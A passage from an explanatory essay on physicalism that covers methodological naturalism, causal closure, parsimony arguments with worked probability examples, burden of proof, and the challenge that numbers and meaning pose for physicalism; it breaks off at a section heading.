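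Supporters of the rule often want to assure religious believers that science is neutral about God. Boudry and colleagues disagree, because if supernatural explanations failed in the past, then in some sense they could have succeeded. They think Barbara Forrest overlooks this when she argues from the success of science to a naturalistic metaphysics. She also holds that nobody could obtain scientific evidence for the supernatural, but if so, the absence of such evidence cannot support her conclusion.

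The usual arguments for the rule are not strong. The philosopher Robert Pennock argues that controlled experiments would be impossible if supernatural beings could break the laws of nature. Boudry and colleagues reply that the interference might be limited and regular. They imagine that prayer turns out to heal people, but only those baptised by a Catholic priest. This would astonish scientists, but they could study it and carry on with the rest of their work.

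Other defenders of the rule say that nobody can test claims about an all-powerful God, who could produce any observation. This is true of a God who deliberately hides, but equally true of garden elves who vanish whenever anyone looks. More specific claims can be tested. In 2006 Herbert Benson and colleagues reported a trial of prayer with 1,802 heart-bypass patients, and found that patients who were prayed for recovered no better.

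Pennock also suggests that anything scientists could understand would be natural by definition. On that definition, a confirmed designer of life would be natural too, so the rule would exclude nothing that anyone could discover. Physicalists face the same problem when they define "physical" as whatever an ideal physics includes.

The biologist and philosopher Martin Mahner went further than the defenders of the rule. In 2012 he argued that scientists must presuppose that supernatural entities do not exist, because a spirit, if one existed, could tamper with any experiment or with the experimenter's reasoning. Fishman and Boudry (2013) reply in *Does Science Presuppose Naturalism (or Anything at All)?* that "presuppose" can mean either that science could not succeed if a principle were false or that scientists are not allowed to consider evidence against it.

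Science can succeed only in a world with some regularity, but scientists do not have to assume in advance how much there is, because they can find out. Immanuel Kant held that physical science would be impossible without Euclidean space and absolute time. If physicists had therefore refused to consider evidence against either, they would have had to reject Einstein's theory of relativity.

The same distinction applies to causal closure. Physiologists may have succeeded because nothing non-physical interferes with nerves, but they could still have discovered that something does. Fishman and Boudry list observations that would at least tentatively support the supernatural, such as people's mental faculties persisting after their brains are destroyed.

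### Kim and Lewontin on commitment

Many physicalists speak as if scientists do take closure for granted. In a 1996 passage that Buhler quotes, Jaegwon Kim wrote that a working neuroscientist surely does not think a complete account of the brain must include immaterial souls. He added that most physicalists accept closure both as a metaphysical doctrine and as "an indispensable methodological presupposition of the physical sciences".

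Buhler considers using this remark to argue that closure is true, since its truth would best explain why researchers do well when they assume it. He objects that data collected under an assumption cannot be evidence for it. He also gives another plausible explanation of the success, which is that it helps to concentrate on one thing. A mathematician might make great progress by assuming that all problems have mathematical solutions, but she would be wrong to conclude that mathematics can solve the problems of friendship and politics.

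The example of the mathematician is good, but the principle about data is too strong. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier assumed Newton's theory of gravity when he calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to explain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Observers found Neptune within about a degree of that place, which was strong evidence for the theory he had assumed. He later used the same theory to propose a planet closer to the Sun than Mercury. Nobody found one, and Einstein explained Mercury's orbit without such a planet, so astronomers who took Newton's theory for granted still discovered where it fails.

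They could do so because Newton's theory makes definite predictions. Closure makes none by itself, so it can gain support only together with more definite claims, such as claims about which currents make a nerve fire. Buhler himself allows that an assumption gains support when it leads to the discovery of new data.

In a 1997 review of a book by the astronomer Carl Sagan, the geneticist Richard Lewontin wrote that scientists take the side of science because "we have a prior commitment, a commitment to materialism". In his view, scientists start from a belief in material causes and then devise methods and concepts that produce material explanations, which the methods of science do not themselves compel them to accept. Critics of evolution had long accused scientists of starting from this belief, and Phillip Johnson, one of the leaders of the intelligent design movement, made the accusation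 central to his book *Darwin on Trial*.

If Lewontin were right, and nothing could shake scientists' commitment to materialism, they would be in the bottom row of the table. But his account does not fit the history of physiology well, since most researchers gave up belief in vital and mental forces only as they learned how nerve cells work. Even an accurate account of why scientists are materialists would not settle whether the evidence supports materialism.

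### From scientific method to physicalism

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Stoljar sets out an argument that he finds rather more persuasive than the causal argument:

1. It is rational to let the methods of natural science guide our metaphysical beliefs.
2. The picture of the world to which those methods lead is physicalism.

Therefore it is rational to believe physicalism.

Stoljar adds "or, more briefly that physicalism is true", but that is a stronger conclusion than that physicalism is rational to believe. In 1800 it was rational to believe that space is Euclidean, but the belief was false. At best, the argument shows that physicalism is the most reasonable view to hold now.

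Few philosophers openly reject the premise that we should be guided by science, which goes back to Quine's view that metaphysics and science are continuous. Whether the premise is acceptable depends on the methods of science. If they include a rule against non-natural causes, they would lead to a naturalistic picture whatever the world was like, and it would not be rational to let them guide us on whether anything non-natural exists. If scientists only have a habit of looking for natural causes, which evidence could overturn, the premise is reasonable.

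On that second reading, someone still has to show that the methods lead to physicalism. Stoljar mostly answers reasons for doubting it. One objection is that biology and psychology cannot be reduced to physics, but physicalism does not require such a reduction. Another is that vitalists had a non-physicalist picture of the world, but this shows only that other pictures are possible, and Stoljar claims only that physicalism is the most likely one at the moment.

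These are fair answers, but the positive support has to come from the same record of scientific explanations that Melnyk and Papineau use. Anyone who doubts their induction therefore has the same reason to doubt Stoljar's premise. Scientists publish claims about nerves, genes and stars, but their results do not include the claim that nothing else exists. Buhler cites a 2009 Pew Research Center survey in which a majority of American scientists said they believed in God or a higher power. Many people who use scientific methods every day do not become physicalists, although their religious beliefs may have other sources.

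Stoljar himself gives a reason for caution. He thinks we live in an overwhelmingly physicalist intellectual culture, so people demand less of an argument for physicalism than of one against it.

Noam Chomsky objects to the whole debate. He thinks that if arguing for physicalism is just part of science, calling it metaphysics is misleading. If it is something different, it is unclear what method it uses and why physicalists, who usually trust scientific methods, would pursue it. Stoljar answers that philosophers of mind are asking how far a scientific account of the mind can go, with physicalism as their background assumption. That may describe the philosophy of mind well, but then physicalists cannot count the assumption's popularity as support for it.

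### Testing theories of consciousness

Kleiner and Hartmann (2021) argue in *The Closure of the Physical, Consciousness and Scientific Practice* that scientists who study consciousness should not presuppose closure. These scientists test rival theories about which brain processes go with conscious experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious roughly when the brain makes it available to many of its systems at once. Integrated information theory instead ties consciousness to how much a system's parts work as a unified whole.

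Kleiner and Hartmann say that a theory of consciousness obeys closure if and only if it makes no change to the physical events that natural scientists explain, predict or otherwise determine, now or in the future. If a theory obeys closure, every physical event that occurs according to it has a counterpart among the events natural science covers, and the two differ at most in wording.

They then point out that researchers have to store or transmit their results before they can analyse them. A hard disk stores data as the directions in which tiny magnetic regions point, so two copies of a disk cannot hold different data unless some of those directions differ. The same is true of ink on paper and of the sound waves of a spoken answer. Physical events therefore fix the data. We can write this as a function *d*, which takes a set of physical events and gives the results that an experiment could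 have. For any two theories *T*<sub>1</sub> and *T*<sub>2</sub> that obey closure,

*d*(*P*<sub>T1</sub>) = *d*(*P*<sub>P</sub>) = *d*(*P*<sub>T2</sub>).

The two theories allow the same results in every experiment, so no experiment can favour one over the other. Kleiner and Hartmann call an assumption unscientific if it makes all the rival theories that obey it impossible to tell apart. They argue that causal closure does this too, since it implies that natural scientists could in principle explain every physical event that anyone can explain.

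The equation follows from the definitions, but it is hard for a theory to obey closure in their sense. Suppose a word flashes on a screen and a volunteer presses a button if she sees it. One theory predicts a burst of activity at the front of her brain whenever she presses the button, and another predicts none. Electrodes can show which is right. The losing theory included a physical event that did not happen, so that event had no counterpart in *P*<sub>P</sub>, and the theory never obeyed closure. Theories that do obey closure make no false claims about physical events, so no experiment can separate them. Researchers can therefore believe that closure is true of the world and still test theories that may be wrong about the brain.

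Kleiner and Hartmann allow that theories can be wrong about physical events and that experiments may reveal this. Their argument does show that experiments alone cannot settle every disagreement between theories. Two theories might agree about every nerve impulse and every press of the button, and disagree only about whether the volunteer consciously saw the word. Researchers would then have to choose on other grounds, such as simplicity.

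The problem arises for any theory that links experience to physical events and leaves the events as they are, including theories that identify experiences with brain states and theories on which experience is an illusion. Kleiner and Hartmann say it does not arise for theories of temperature or life. If physicists changed their theory of how temperature depends on particles, they would also have to change their account of how the particles' states are distributed, which experiments could check. So their argument does not undermine the physical explanations of heat, digestion or infection that Melnyk relies on. It also does not show that closure is false, because a true principle might leave some questions that experiments cannot answer.

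Kleiner and Hartmann conclude that researchers should give up closure and that theorists should state how consciousness affects what people report. Some theorists already do something like this. In 2021, David Chalmers and Kelvin McQueen explored the idea that consciousness helps cause the collapse of the wave function, the change a quantum system seems to undergo when measured. *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* (Kleiner 2019) had already treated closure as an optional assumption for people who build such models. A scientist who leaves it out can still do experiments, and if her model changes the probabilities of physical events, others can compare her predictions with those of standard physics.

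## Is physicalism simpler or better supported than its rivals?

J. J. C. Smart argued in *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959) that rival theories of the mind agree about every observation, so we should choose the simplest. Physicalists have used his argument ever since, but it is hard to say why a simpler theory of the mind should be more likely to be true.

### One thing or two

Suppose neuroscientists discovered that people are in pain when, and only when, their C-fibres fire. A dualist could say that the pain and the firing are two things linked by a law of nature. An identity theorist would say that they are one thing with two names, just as the morning star and the evening star are both Venus. Both would expect the same result from every brain scan. According to *Are Sensations Still Brain Processes?*, Smart therefore thought we should judge theories of the mind by virtues such as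 simplicity and parsimony (assuming no more things than necessary).

Smart compared the choice between physicalism and dualism to one in geology. In 1857 the naturalist Philip Gosse suggested that God had created the Earth a few thousand years ago, complete with fossils. No fossil could refute Gosse, but his theory can't explain many details that geologists can. Smart thought that dualists, similarly, must accept a long list of special laws, each linking one kind of sensation to an enormously complicated pattern of brain activity.

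Richard Brandt and Jaegwon Kim gave a more formal version in *The Logic of the Identity Theory* (1967). If *M* is a mental property and *B* a brain property, we can compare two claims:

- Correlation: at any time, a person has *M* if and only if that person has *B*.
- Identity: *M* = *B*.

The claim that mental and physical events are identical entails that they are correlated but goes further, and no observation could support the extra claim separately. Brandt and Kim therefore accepted identity for its economy.

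In *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005), Kim later rejected a popular argument of this kind, that we should accept identity because it best explains the correlation. If pain is C-fibre firing, then "pain occurs when C-fibres fire" means only that pain occurs when pain occurs, which needs no explanation. Kim concluded that identity eliminates the correlation rather than explaining it.

He may be right about the word "explain", but an identity theorist does not need it. If pain is C-fibre firing, the two must occur together, whereas two separate things might not. Finding them together therefore favours identity, but only to the extent that a dualist had reason to doubt that they would occur together.

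William Lycan, a materialist, gives simplicity a smaller role. In a passage that Pollack (2008) quotes on a blog, he calls it "a very posterior reason" for preferring a hypothesis, because it can break a tie only when nearly everything else is equal. Dualists would say there is no tie, since they have found many features that seem to distinguish mental events from brain events. Huemer (2009) points out in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?* that Smart himself later had second thoughts about his appeal to simplicity.

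### When a simpler theory is more likely to be true

Huemer gives the example of a lamp and a computer that go off at the same moment. A power cut would explain this, and so would a burnt-out bulb together with a computer crash. The power cut is the better explanation because it would turn both off at once, whereas two separate faults could have happened at different times.

Now suppose you left both on, went away for six months, and returned to find them off. Two separate faults are now more likely than a power cut, since power cuts are usually short and this one would have had to begin just before you came home. The power cut is still the simpler explanation, but its simplicity is no longer a reason to believe it.

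In both cases, the evidence supports whichever explanation made it more probable. Simple theories often benefit from this rule because they allow fewer results. If a simple theory allows two equally probable results and a complex theory allows four, a result that both allow has a probability of ½ on the simple theory and ¼ on the complex one. Observing that result doubles the odds in favour of the simple theory.

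The philosopher of science Elliott Sober also thinks that simplicity needs a justification of this sort. In Sober (2026), in *Ockham's Razor*, he writes that when the principle is plausible, its justification usually depends on empirical assumptions. Steel, in *Ockham's Razors*, a review of Sober's 2015 book, explains that Sober recognises one other main justification, which is that simple models can be better at predicting new data. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed in 1973 how to estimate a model's predictive accuracy. One version of his score is

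score = log *L* − *k*,

where *L* is the probability of the data according to the best-fitting version of the model, and *k* is the number of adjustable quantities in it.

Suppose two models relate people's reports of pain to the firing rate of their nerves. The first has two adjustable quantities and a log *L* of −52. The second has five and fits slightly better, with a log *L* of −50. Subtracting the number of adjustable quantities from log *L* gives the first a score of −54 and the second a score of −55. The simpler model is the better choice because the second has probably fitted some of the random error in the data. This doesn't help Smart, because a dualist and an identity theorist can use the same equation to predict the same reports and so get the same score.

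McIntyre (2026), in *Parsimony and Overfitting*, argues that philosophers can't borrow this justification from scientists. Scientists have good reason to avoid complex models because their data contain noise. Philosophers often rely on intuitions, whose errors usually come from systematic bias, and a preference for simple theories does not correct that bias. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, argue that even in science, parsimony is not a universal guide to progress.

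### Did physicalists take a risk?

Huemer denies that physicalism gains support from the rule about probability. Physicalists can adjust their theory to fit any correlations that neuroscientists find, just as freely as dualists can adjust their laws. If pain had been correlated with the firing of different nerve fibres, physicalists would have identified pain with the firing of those fibres.

Bradley (2017), in *Philosophers should prefer simpler theories*, replies that Huemer is looking at the wrong evidence. The identity theory could still have been true if pain had correlated with D-fibres, but not if pain had correlated with no type of brain state at all. Because the identity theory ruled out this lack of correlation and dualism did not, the discovery of regular correlations supports the identity theory.

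Bradley makes the same point about causal closure. Physicalism entails closure, while dualism leaves it open. If *q* is the probability that closure holds given that dualism is true, then learning that closure holds multiplies the odds of physicalism against dualism by

1/*q*.

Suppose 80 percent of our confidence in dualism goes to versions in which minds affect matter, and the rest to versions that entail closure. Then *q* is 0.2, and the odds in favour of physicalism become five times as high. But if we take only epiphenomenalist dualism seriously, *q* is 1 and the odds do not change, a consequence Bradley accepts.

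Bradley shows that simplicity can matter in philosophy, but it supports the identity theory only as far as the evidence allows. Huemer objects that nobody has observed that closure holds, because scientists have not yet explained every change in the brain. Bradley answers that closure appears to hold, and that this is enough to favour physicalism. The strength of that support depends on whether researchers would have noticed an exception to closure. They would have noticed a vital force that powered the muscles, but probably not a mind that opened a few extra ion channels.

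The correlations are also weaker evidence for physicalism than they seem. Gertler notes in *Dualism* that dualists who share a scientific outlook generally expect laws of nature to link experiences to brain processes. These dualists took much the same risk of being refuted as Smart did. Many physicalists took less risk, because they reject the identity theory and so do not expect one-to-one correlations between types of mental and physical state.

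### Counting the possible theories

Some philosophers think that simple theories are more probable before we have any evidence. There is a limit to how simple a theory can be but no limit to how complicated it can be, and the probabilities of all degrees of complexity must add up to 1. We could make them add up to 1 by giving theories with one basic kind of thing a probability of ½, theories with two kinds ¼, theories with three kinds ⅛ and so on. Huemer objects that physicalists and dualists are not choosing a number from a series, because they agree that mental and physical states exist and disagree about how these are related.

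Another argument relies on the number of theories at each level of complexity. If we divide the probability equally between simple and complex theories, and there are more complex ones, each complex theory gets a smaller share. Huemer finds that in this case there are more simple theories. At least three have one basic kind of thing: physicalism, idealism and neutral monism (where the basic kind is neutral between mind and matter). There seems to be only one dualist theory.

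Bradley answers that two-kind theories could pair any of the possible kinds, including kinds that nobody believes in. If there are *n* possible kinds, there are *n* one-kind theories and *n*(*n* − 1)/2 two-kind theories. Give each group half of the probability. A single one-kind theory then gets 1/(2*n*), and a single two-kind theory gets 1/(*n*(*n* − 1)). Dividing the first by the second gives the advantage of the simpler theory:

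(*n* − 1)/2.

With four possible kinds, physicalism has a probability of ⅛ and mind-body dualism 1/12, so physicalism is one and a half times as probable. With three kinds they are equally probable, and with two, dualism is twice as probable. With 21 kinds, physicalism is ten times as probable.

Bradley's examples of further kinds include numbers, angels and Greek gods, all of which are possible for all we know before looking at the evidence. But it is hard to believe that thinking of more gods should make us more confident that minds are physical and not a separate basic kind. The calculation also gives idealism the same starting probability as physicalism. *The Perils of Parsimony* (Roche 2018) rejects the general claim that, other things being equal, the more parsimonious theory is more probable.

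### Saying nothing and denying

Sober separates two principles that people call Ockham's razor. Suppose that brain activity is enough to explain why an arm moved. Someone who uses the "razor of silence" offers no opinion about whether a soul was also involved, while someone who uses the "razor of denial" concludes that no soul was involved.

We can easily justify leaving souls out of an explanation of why an arm moved. Let *A* be the claim that brain activity was enough to move the arm, and *B* the claim that a soul was also involved. *A* is at least as probable as "*A* and *B*", because *A* is true whenever both are. But "*A* and not *B*", which denies that a soul was involved, can be less probable than "*A* and *B*". If we are 90 percent sure of *A*, we can consistently give 60 percent to "*A* and *B*" and 30 percent to "*A* and not *B*".

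Scientists can do their work with the razor of silence alone. Sober's example is the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who argued that researchers could leave inner states out of their explanations of behaviour, which is not the same as denying that they exist. Physicalists need the razor of denial, because they claim that there is nothing over and above the physical. The causal argument may need it too, if the only objection to a second cause of every action is that it would be superfluous. To justify denial, physicalists need some reason to think that souls are improbable, not just unnecessary.

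### Emergentism and idealism

So far, the comparison has mostly been with dualism. Emergentists agree with physicalists that everything consists of physical matter, but they add basic powers that emerge only in complex wholes. Gertler distinguishes parsimony (having few basic kinds of thing) from elegance (having few basic laws). An emergentist can be as parsimonious about substances as a physicalist, but needs extra laws linking arrangements of matter to the powers they produce.

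Emergentists have sometimes made testable claims. The philosopher C. D. Broad argued in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925) that, as far as anyone knew, nobody could deduce the properties of silver chloride from those of silver and chlorine. The quantum theory of chemical bonds seriously undermined this view, but it does not refute the view that only brains have emergent powers, since nobody has yet tested a whole brain for such powers.

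Idealism is as parsimonious as physicalism and need not conflict with any scientific result. An idealist can accept every equation in physics as a description of the order in which experiences occur. The measurements on dogs, squid and nerve cells therefore count against dualists who believe that minds exert forces on matter, but not against idealists, who think that the animals and the measuring instruments are also mental.

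One argument for physicalism is that it explains what happens when nobody is looking. Suppose you light a candle, leave the room and come back an hour later to find it shorter. The physicalist says that it kept burning. An idealist who does without God can say only that anyone who had stayed would have seen a burning candle, and must treat this as a basic fact. The physicalist's account seems better, because one burning candle explains everything that different observers would have seen. It has less of an advantage over the idealism of the eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley, who thought that God perceives everything. Berkeley could also say that the candle kept burning, because his account contains a complete, orderly world in God's mind.

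The table compares the views on economy and on the risk of refutation.

| View | Basic kinds of thing | Basic laws about minds | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicalism | One | None | Particles in living brains that break the laws of physics |
| Dualism in which minds move matter | Two | Yes | A complete physical explanation of human action |
| Epiphenomenalism | Two | Yes | Mental states that vary without any regular connection to the brain |
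| Emergentism | One kind of matter, with extra basic powers | Yes | Accurate predictions of a whole brain's behaviour from its parts |
| Idealism | One | All basic laws concern minds | Perhaps nothing observable |

None of these observations would be conclusive. As Huemer notes, physicalists could always propose an undiscovered physical cause, and dualists could retreat to epiphenomenalism.

Grygianiec (2016), in *Steps Towards Anti-Physicalism*, believes that physicalism is false but concedes that scientific practice supports it better than it supports its rivals. He also maintains that someone can accept everything scientists have established and still reject physicalism. These two claims are consistent, just as Melnyk can accept a version of physicalism that he thinks is probably false.

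Precision is harder to compare. Dualists have no equations for the behaviour of souls, but the claim that everything is physical is as vague as the word "physical". Dualists may face a version of Hempel's dilemma too.

### Who bears the burden of proof?

Physicalists often say that dualists bear the burden of proof for believing in something extra. Bertrand Russell's teapot example supports this reasoning. If someone said that a china teapot too small for telescopes to detect was orbiting the Sun, nobody could disprove it, but it would be absurd to believe it, or even to treat the question as open.

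The analogy between souls and an orbiting teapot is weaker than it looks. We are confident there is no teapot in orbit because we know potters make teapots on Earth, and we have no record of anyone sending one into orbit. We have no similar background knowledge about how many basic kinds of thing a universe is likely to contain.

Gertler suspects that dualism seems to need more proof because of the appeal of simplicity. Some physicalists go further and use simplicity as a reason to distrust the introspective evidence that dualists offer. Gertler objects that simplicity may not be a good enough sign of truth to justify this. Deviatko complains in *Mind-Body Dualism and Asymmetry of Standards of Evidence* that philosophers demand more of arguments for dualism than of arguments for physicalism.

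A physicalist writer on the philosophy site Figs in Winter accuses non-physicalists of confusing what scientists cannot explain now with what they could never explain. That is a fair criticism of anyone who infers dualism from gaps in neuroscience. But physicalists would make a similar mistake if they inferred that minds are physical merely because no argument for dualism has succeeded.

Gertler also argues that neither side can win by observation alone. Physicalism implies that nobody could be physically just like you and have a different mind. Observation can show that something happens, and is therefore possible, but not that something is impossible. Even a perfect correlation between pain and nerve firing might be due to a law of nature that could have been different. Physicalists can answer that if pain is nerve firing, neither could occur without the other, so they only have to establish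 the identity. But to do that they need the argument from economy, or something like it.

A fairer rule is that anyone who makes a claim should support it. That includes physicalists, who claim that nothing exists over and above the physical, as well as dualists, who claim that something does. Only someone who suspends judgement has nothing to prove. Courts put the burden of proof on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one, and an acquittal does not show innocence. There is no similar reason to protect physicalism or dualism from being wrongly rejected.

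### Does every view rest on premises nobody can prove?

A physicalist might reply that the demand for proof is unfair, because nobody can prove a general picture of reality. Ancient Greek sceptics argued more broadly that no belief can be proven. If you give a reason for a belief, someone can ask for a reason for that reason. You then go on for ever, argue in a circle or stop at something you cannot support. The German philosopher Hans Albert named this the Münchhausen trilemma in 1968, after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

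A physicalist might say that minds are physical because closure is true, and that closure is true because physiologists have found no exceptions. If asked why we should trust the physiologists' results, the physicalist will say that instruments and memories are generally reliable. But the evidence that memory is reliable consists largely of remembered successes, so the physicalist must then either argue in a circle or stop giving reasons. Dualists face the same problem when asked why they trust introspection, as do idealists when asked why we should believe only in minds and their experiences.

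The argument shows that no view can be proven without assumptions. This does not make all views equally good, because the same reasoning would make astrology as good as astronomy. Astrologers and astronomers both rely on memory and on reading instruments, but only astronomers can predict eclipses.

Doubt about shared premises weakens the evidence without making the rival views equal. Let *r* be the probability that the methods behind our evidence are reliable. If they are reliable, suppose that the evidence for closure has a probability of 1 on physicalism and 0.2 on dualism, as in the earlier example. If they are unreliable, suppose that we would get the same evidence with a probability of 0.5 on either view. The evidence then multiplies the odds in favour of physicalism by

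(*r* + 0.5(1 − *r*)) / (0.2*r* + 0.5(1 − *r*)).

This equals 5 if the methods are certainly reliable and about 2.1 if there is a 50 percent chance that they are. It falls to 1, which would make the two views equally well supported, only if *r* is zero. But someone who sets *r* at zero could not use evidence to settle any question.

Sceptical arguments matter more when the two sides disagree about the premise being doubted. Physicalists and most dualists agree that rocks and brains exist whether or not anyone experiences them, so they can argue about what brain scans show. Idealists reject that premise, and no experiment can test it, because every experiment ends in someone's experience of the result. A physicalist can still argue that the most natural explanation of what we find when we return to a room is that the candle kept burning while no one was there. But this argument also appeals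 to simplicity, though in explanations rather than in kinds of thing, and neither Akaike's score nor Bradley's way of counting theories supports it.

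## What happens when meaning and numbers do not seem to fit?

Physicalists who appeal to simplicity say that their theory has only one basic kind of thing. But physicists use numbers in almost every equation, and numbers don't seem to be physical. The number seven, for example, has no mass or location. Philosophers call numbers, sets and propositions abstract objects. Abstract objects cause nothing, so the evidence for causal closure does not bear on them. Anyone who claims that *everything* is physical or depends wholly on the physical therefore needs another way to deal with them.

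### Does 5 + 7 = 12 depend on matter?

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stoljar asks whether 5 + 7 = 12 holds because of some arrangement of atoms. It seems not to, since 5 + 7 would still be 12 if the atoms were arranged differently or didn't exist. The fact therefore seems neither physical nor dependent on anything physical, and one such fact is enough to make physicalism false.

The problem disappears if physicalism requires only supervenience. Arithmetic is the same in every possible world, so no world could match ours physically and differ from it in arithmetic. But this definition of physicalism is too weak. If God existed in every possible world, as some theologians believe, no physical duplicate of our world could lack a God, so the definition would allow physicalism to be true even though God existed.

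Nominalists deny that abstract objects exist. They can easily rewrite some sentences that seem to be about numbers. If A*x* means "*x* is an apple in the bowl", then "there are exactly two apples in the bowl" becomes

∃*x*∃*y* (A*x* ∧ A*y* ∧ *x* ≠ *y* ∧ ∀*z* (A*z* → (*z* = *x* ∨ *z* = *y*))),

which is about apples only. Similarly, 5 + 7 = 12 becomes the claim that if there are exactly five apples in the bowl and exactly seven on the table, there are exactly twelve in all. Logic guarantees this whether or not there are numbers.

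"There are infinitely many prime numbers" is much harder to rewrite, and so is most of physics. By Quine's test, a theory that includes "there is a number that gives the electron's mass in kilograms" requires numbers to exist. Quine accepted sets for this kind of reason. Physicalists who let physicists decide what exists therefore seem to have a reason to accept abstract objects.

Fictionalists are nominalists who say that "1 + 1 = 2" is true only in the story of mathematics, as "Commander Data was on the Enterprise" is true only in *Star Trek*. Schneider argues in *Idealism, or Something Near Enough* that physicalists can't take this view. Physicalists explain minds by physics, and physicists use mathematics to identify the basic physical things. But fictionalists explain mathematics by human interests, such as what people find useful or beautiful. Schneider concludes that a physicalist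 who is also a fictionalist explains minds by something that depends on minds.

This objection confuses a description with the thing it describes. A rock with a mass of 5 kilograms also has a mass of about 11 pounds, and the rock stays the same when we switch units. People invented the kilogram, but the rock would have been just as heavy if they hadn't. Schneider agrees that mathematics merely describes the universe, but she wants physicalists to explain how it can do so if numbers don't exist.

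Her other objection to fictionalism is stronger. If mathematical statements are untrue, so are the laws of physics as physicists write them. Hartry Field tried to solve this problem in 1980 by rewriting Newton's theory of gravity without numbers. He replaced coordinates with relations among points of space and time, such as one point lying between two others. Schneider replies that in string theory and loop quantum gravity, space and time are not basic, so we can't use them to say what the basic things are. Neither theory has been confirmed. A more immediate difficulty for Field's approach is that nobody has rewritten all of today's physics this way.

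Physicalists could instead accept that numbers exist. Schneider thinks they would then lose their advantage in simplicity over dualists, because they would believe in two realms, one concrete and one abstract. Gene Witmer replies in *Platonistic Physicalism without Tears* (2017) that physicalism is consistent with abstract objects and that the problems Schneider raises are not serious.

Physicalists have a good answer on simplicity, at least. Dualists use the same physics, so if physics requires numbers, dualists need three kinds of thing (physical things, minds and numbers) and physicalists need only two. Schneider suggests that dualists can explain mathematics in terms of minds, which they already treat as basic. But if the differences between kinds of particle depend on human minds, it is hard to see how those differences existed before people did. She prefers a theory in which the basic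 physical things have properties that are precursors of consciousness, which avoids this problem but is far from ordinary dualism.

### Defending the claim or narrowing it

Nominalists defend the claim that everything is physical or depends on the physical. Other responses change the claim so that numbers no longer count against it.

One proposal is that everything is physical or *topic-neutral*, or depends on things that are. A topic-neutral property is one that things could have in a wholly physical world, a wholly spiritual one or a world made of water. An example is the property of being such that 5 + 7 = 12. The exemption isn't arbitrary, because arithmetic would be the same if dualism were true, so physicalists and dualists can't be disagreeing about it. But someone who thinks that numbers are objects, and not just properties, still has to explain how they fit in.

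A different proposal, which Stoljar credits partly to Shamik Dasgupta, applies physicalism only to facts that are *apt* to hold because of other facts. It makes sense to ask what makes it true that a woman is in pain, whether or not the answer is physical, but it may make no sense to ask this about 5 + 7 = 12, just as it may make no sense to ask what makes triangles have three sides.

Dasgupta considered a related puzzle. Suppose a pattern of nerve firing makes it the case that the woman is in pain. The fact that it does so is a fact about pain, so physicalists have to say whether that fact is physical too. If it depends on some further fact, the same question arises about that one. Raven (2024) answers that physicalism requires a physical basis only for "circumstantial" facts, roughly those that depend on how things happen to be. Facts about how the physical accounts for everything else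 may mention non-physical things, as long as they aren't circumstantial.

Any restriction of this kind needs an independent test for which facts are exempt. Otherwise a dualist could say the laws linking minds to brains are exempt too. Raven's version seems to meet this requirement, because dualists usually think those laws could have been different, which would make them circumstantial and so not exempt.

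There are reasons for these restrictions, but they narrow the claim. A chemist who says that all metals are solid at room temperature and then learns about mercury can change the claim to "all metals except mercury", but the original claim was still false. Physicalists who exempt arithmetic still deny that there are souls and vital forces, but they no longer claim that everything is physical or depends on the physical.

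Physicalists who define the physical as whatever is not fundamentally mental, as Wilson does in part and as Montero's negative approach suggests, may not need to exempt anything from physicalism. Numbers aren't minds, so their existence would not refute the claim that nothing is fundamentally mental, though that claim is narrower than the usual one that everything is physical.

Szabó (2023), in *Physicalism Without the Idols of Mathematics*, takes the opposite course, keeping physicalism and revising the account of mathematics to fit it. He argues that physicalism entails that there is nothing conceptual in logic or mathematics. On his view, the symbols of a formal system are meaningless parts of a physical mechanism, and they acquire meaning only within a physical theory, where they stand for physical things. This leaves it unclear what mathematicians learned when they proved that there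 are infinitely many primes, since no physical theory was involved. Szabó takes physicalism as a premise, so someone who is more confident that the theorem about primes is meaningful than that physicalism is true could use the same argument to reject physicalism.

### Kripke on what words mean

Meaning is a harder case, because most physicalists don't want to deny that words have meanings or to exempt meanings from the claim that everything is physical. Beliefs and sentences are *about* things, such as Vienna or snow, and it isn't obvious how one arrangement of matter can be about another.

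A popular physicalist answer uses dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. Sugar is soluble because it would dissolve if put in water, and nobody thinks this is a problem for physicalism. On the simplest dispositional theory, "red" means red because speakers are disposed to call red things "red".

Saul Kripke attacked this theory in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stoljar illustrates the argument with a woman who uses "red" to mean red. She looks at a white card through rose-tinted spectacles and mistakenly calls it "red". But she is disposed to call white things "red" when she sees them this way, so according to the theory her word "red" means *red, or white and seen through rose-tinted spectacles*. The card fits that description, so the theory implies that she made no mistake.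 Because the theory equates what people ought to say with what they would say, it leaves no room for error.

One reply is that having a disposition takes more than responding in some circumstances. A diamond will burn in oxygen if it is hot enough, but we don't call diamonds flammable. Likewise, the woman would call a white card "red" while wearing odd spectacles, but that does not mean she is disposed to call white things "red". It is hard to say which circumstances count. If they are the ones in which she makes no mistakes, we need to know what "red" means before we can pick them out. For colours, a physicalist might specify daylight and the naked eye. It is much less clear what the corresponding conditions would be for "justice" or "plus".

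Jerry Fodor proposed a more complicated theory, in which mistaken uses of a word depend on correct uses but not the other way round. The woman calls the white card "red" only because she calls red things "red". If she had never learned to apply the word to red things, the spectacles would not have led her to use it, but she would still call red things "red" if nobody had invented tinted lenses. Fodor could therefore identify errors without first saying what the word means. But the woman also calls red things "red" only because they reflect a certain kind of light into her eyes. By the same test, "red" might mean that kind of light and not the colour of the things.

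Other physicalists say that physical facts fix meanings even though nobody could deduce the meanings from those facts, much as chemists needed experiments to discover that water is H<sub>2</sub>O. Stoljar warns that this relies on a disputed view, because some philosophers think we could deduce even such discoveries if we had the rest of the facts.

### A wire that copies ten pulses

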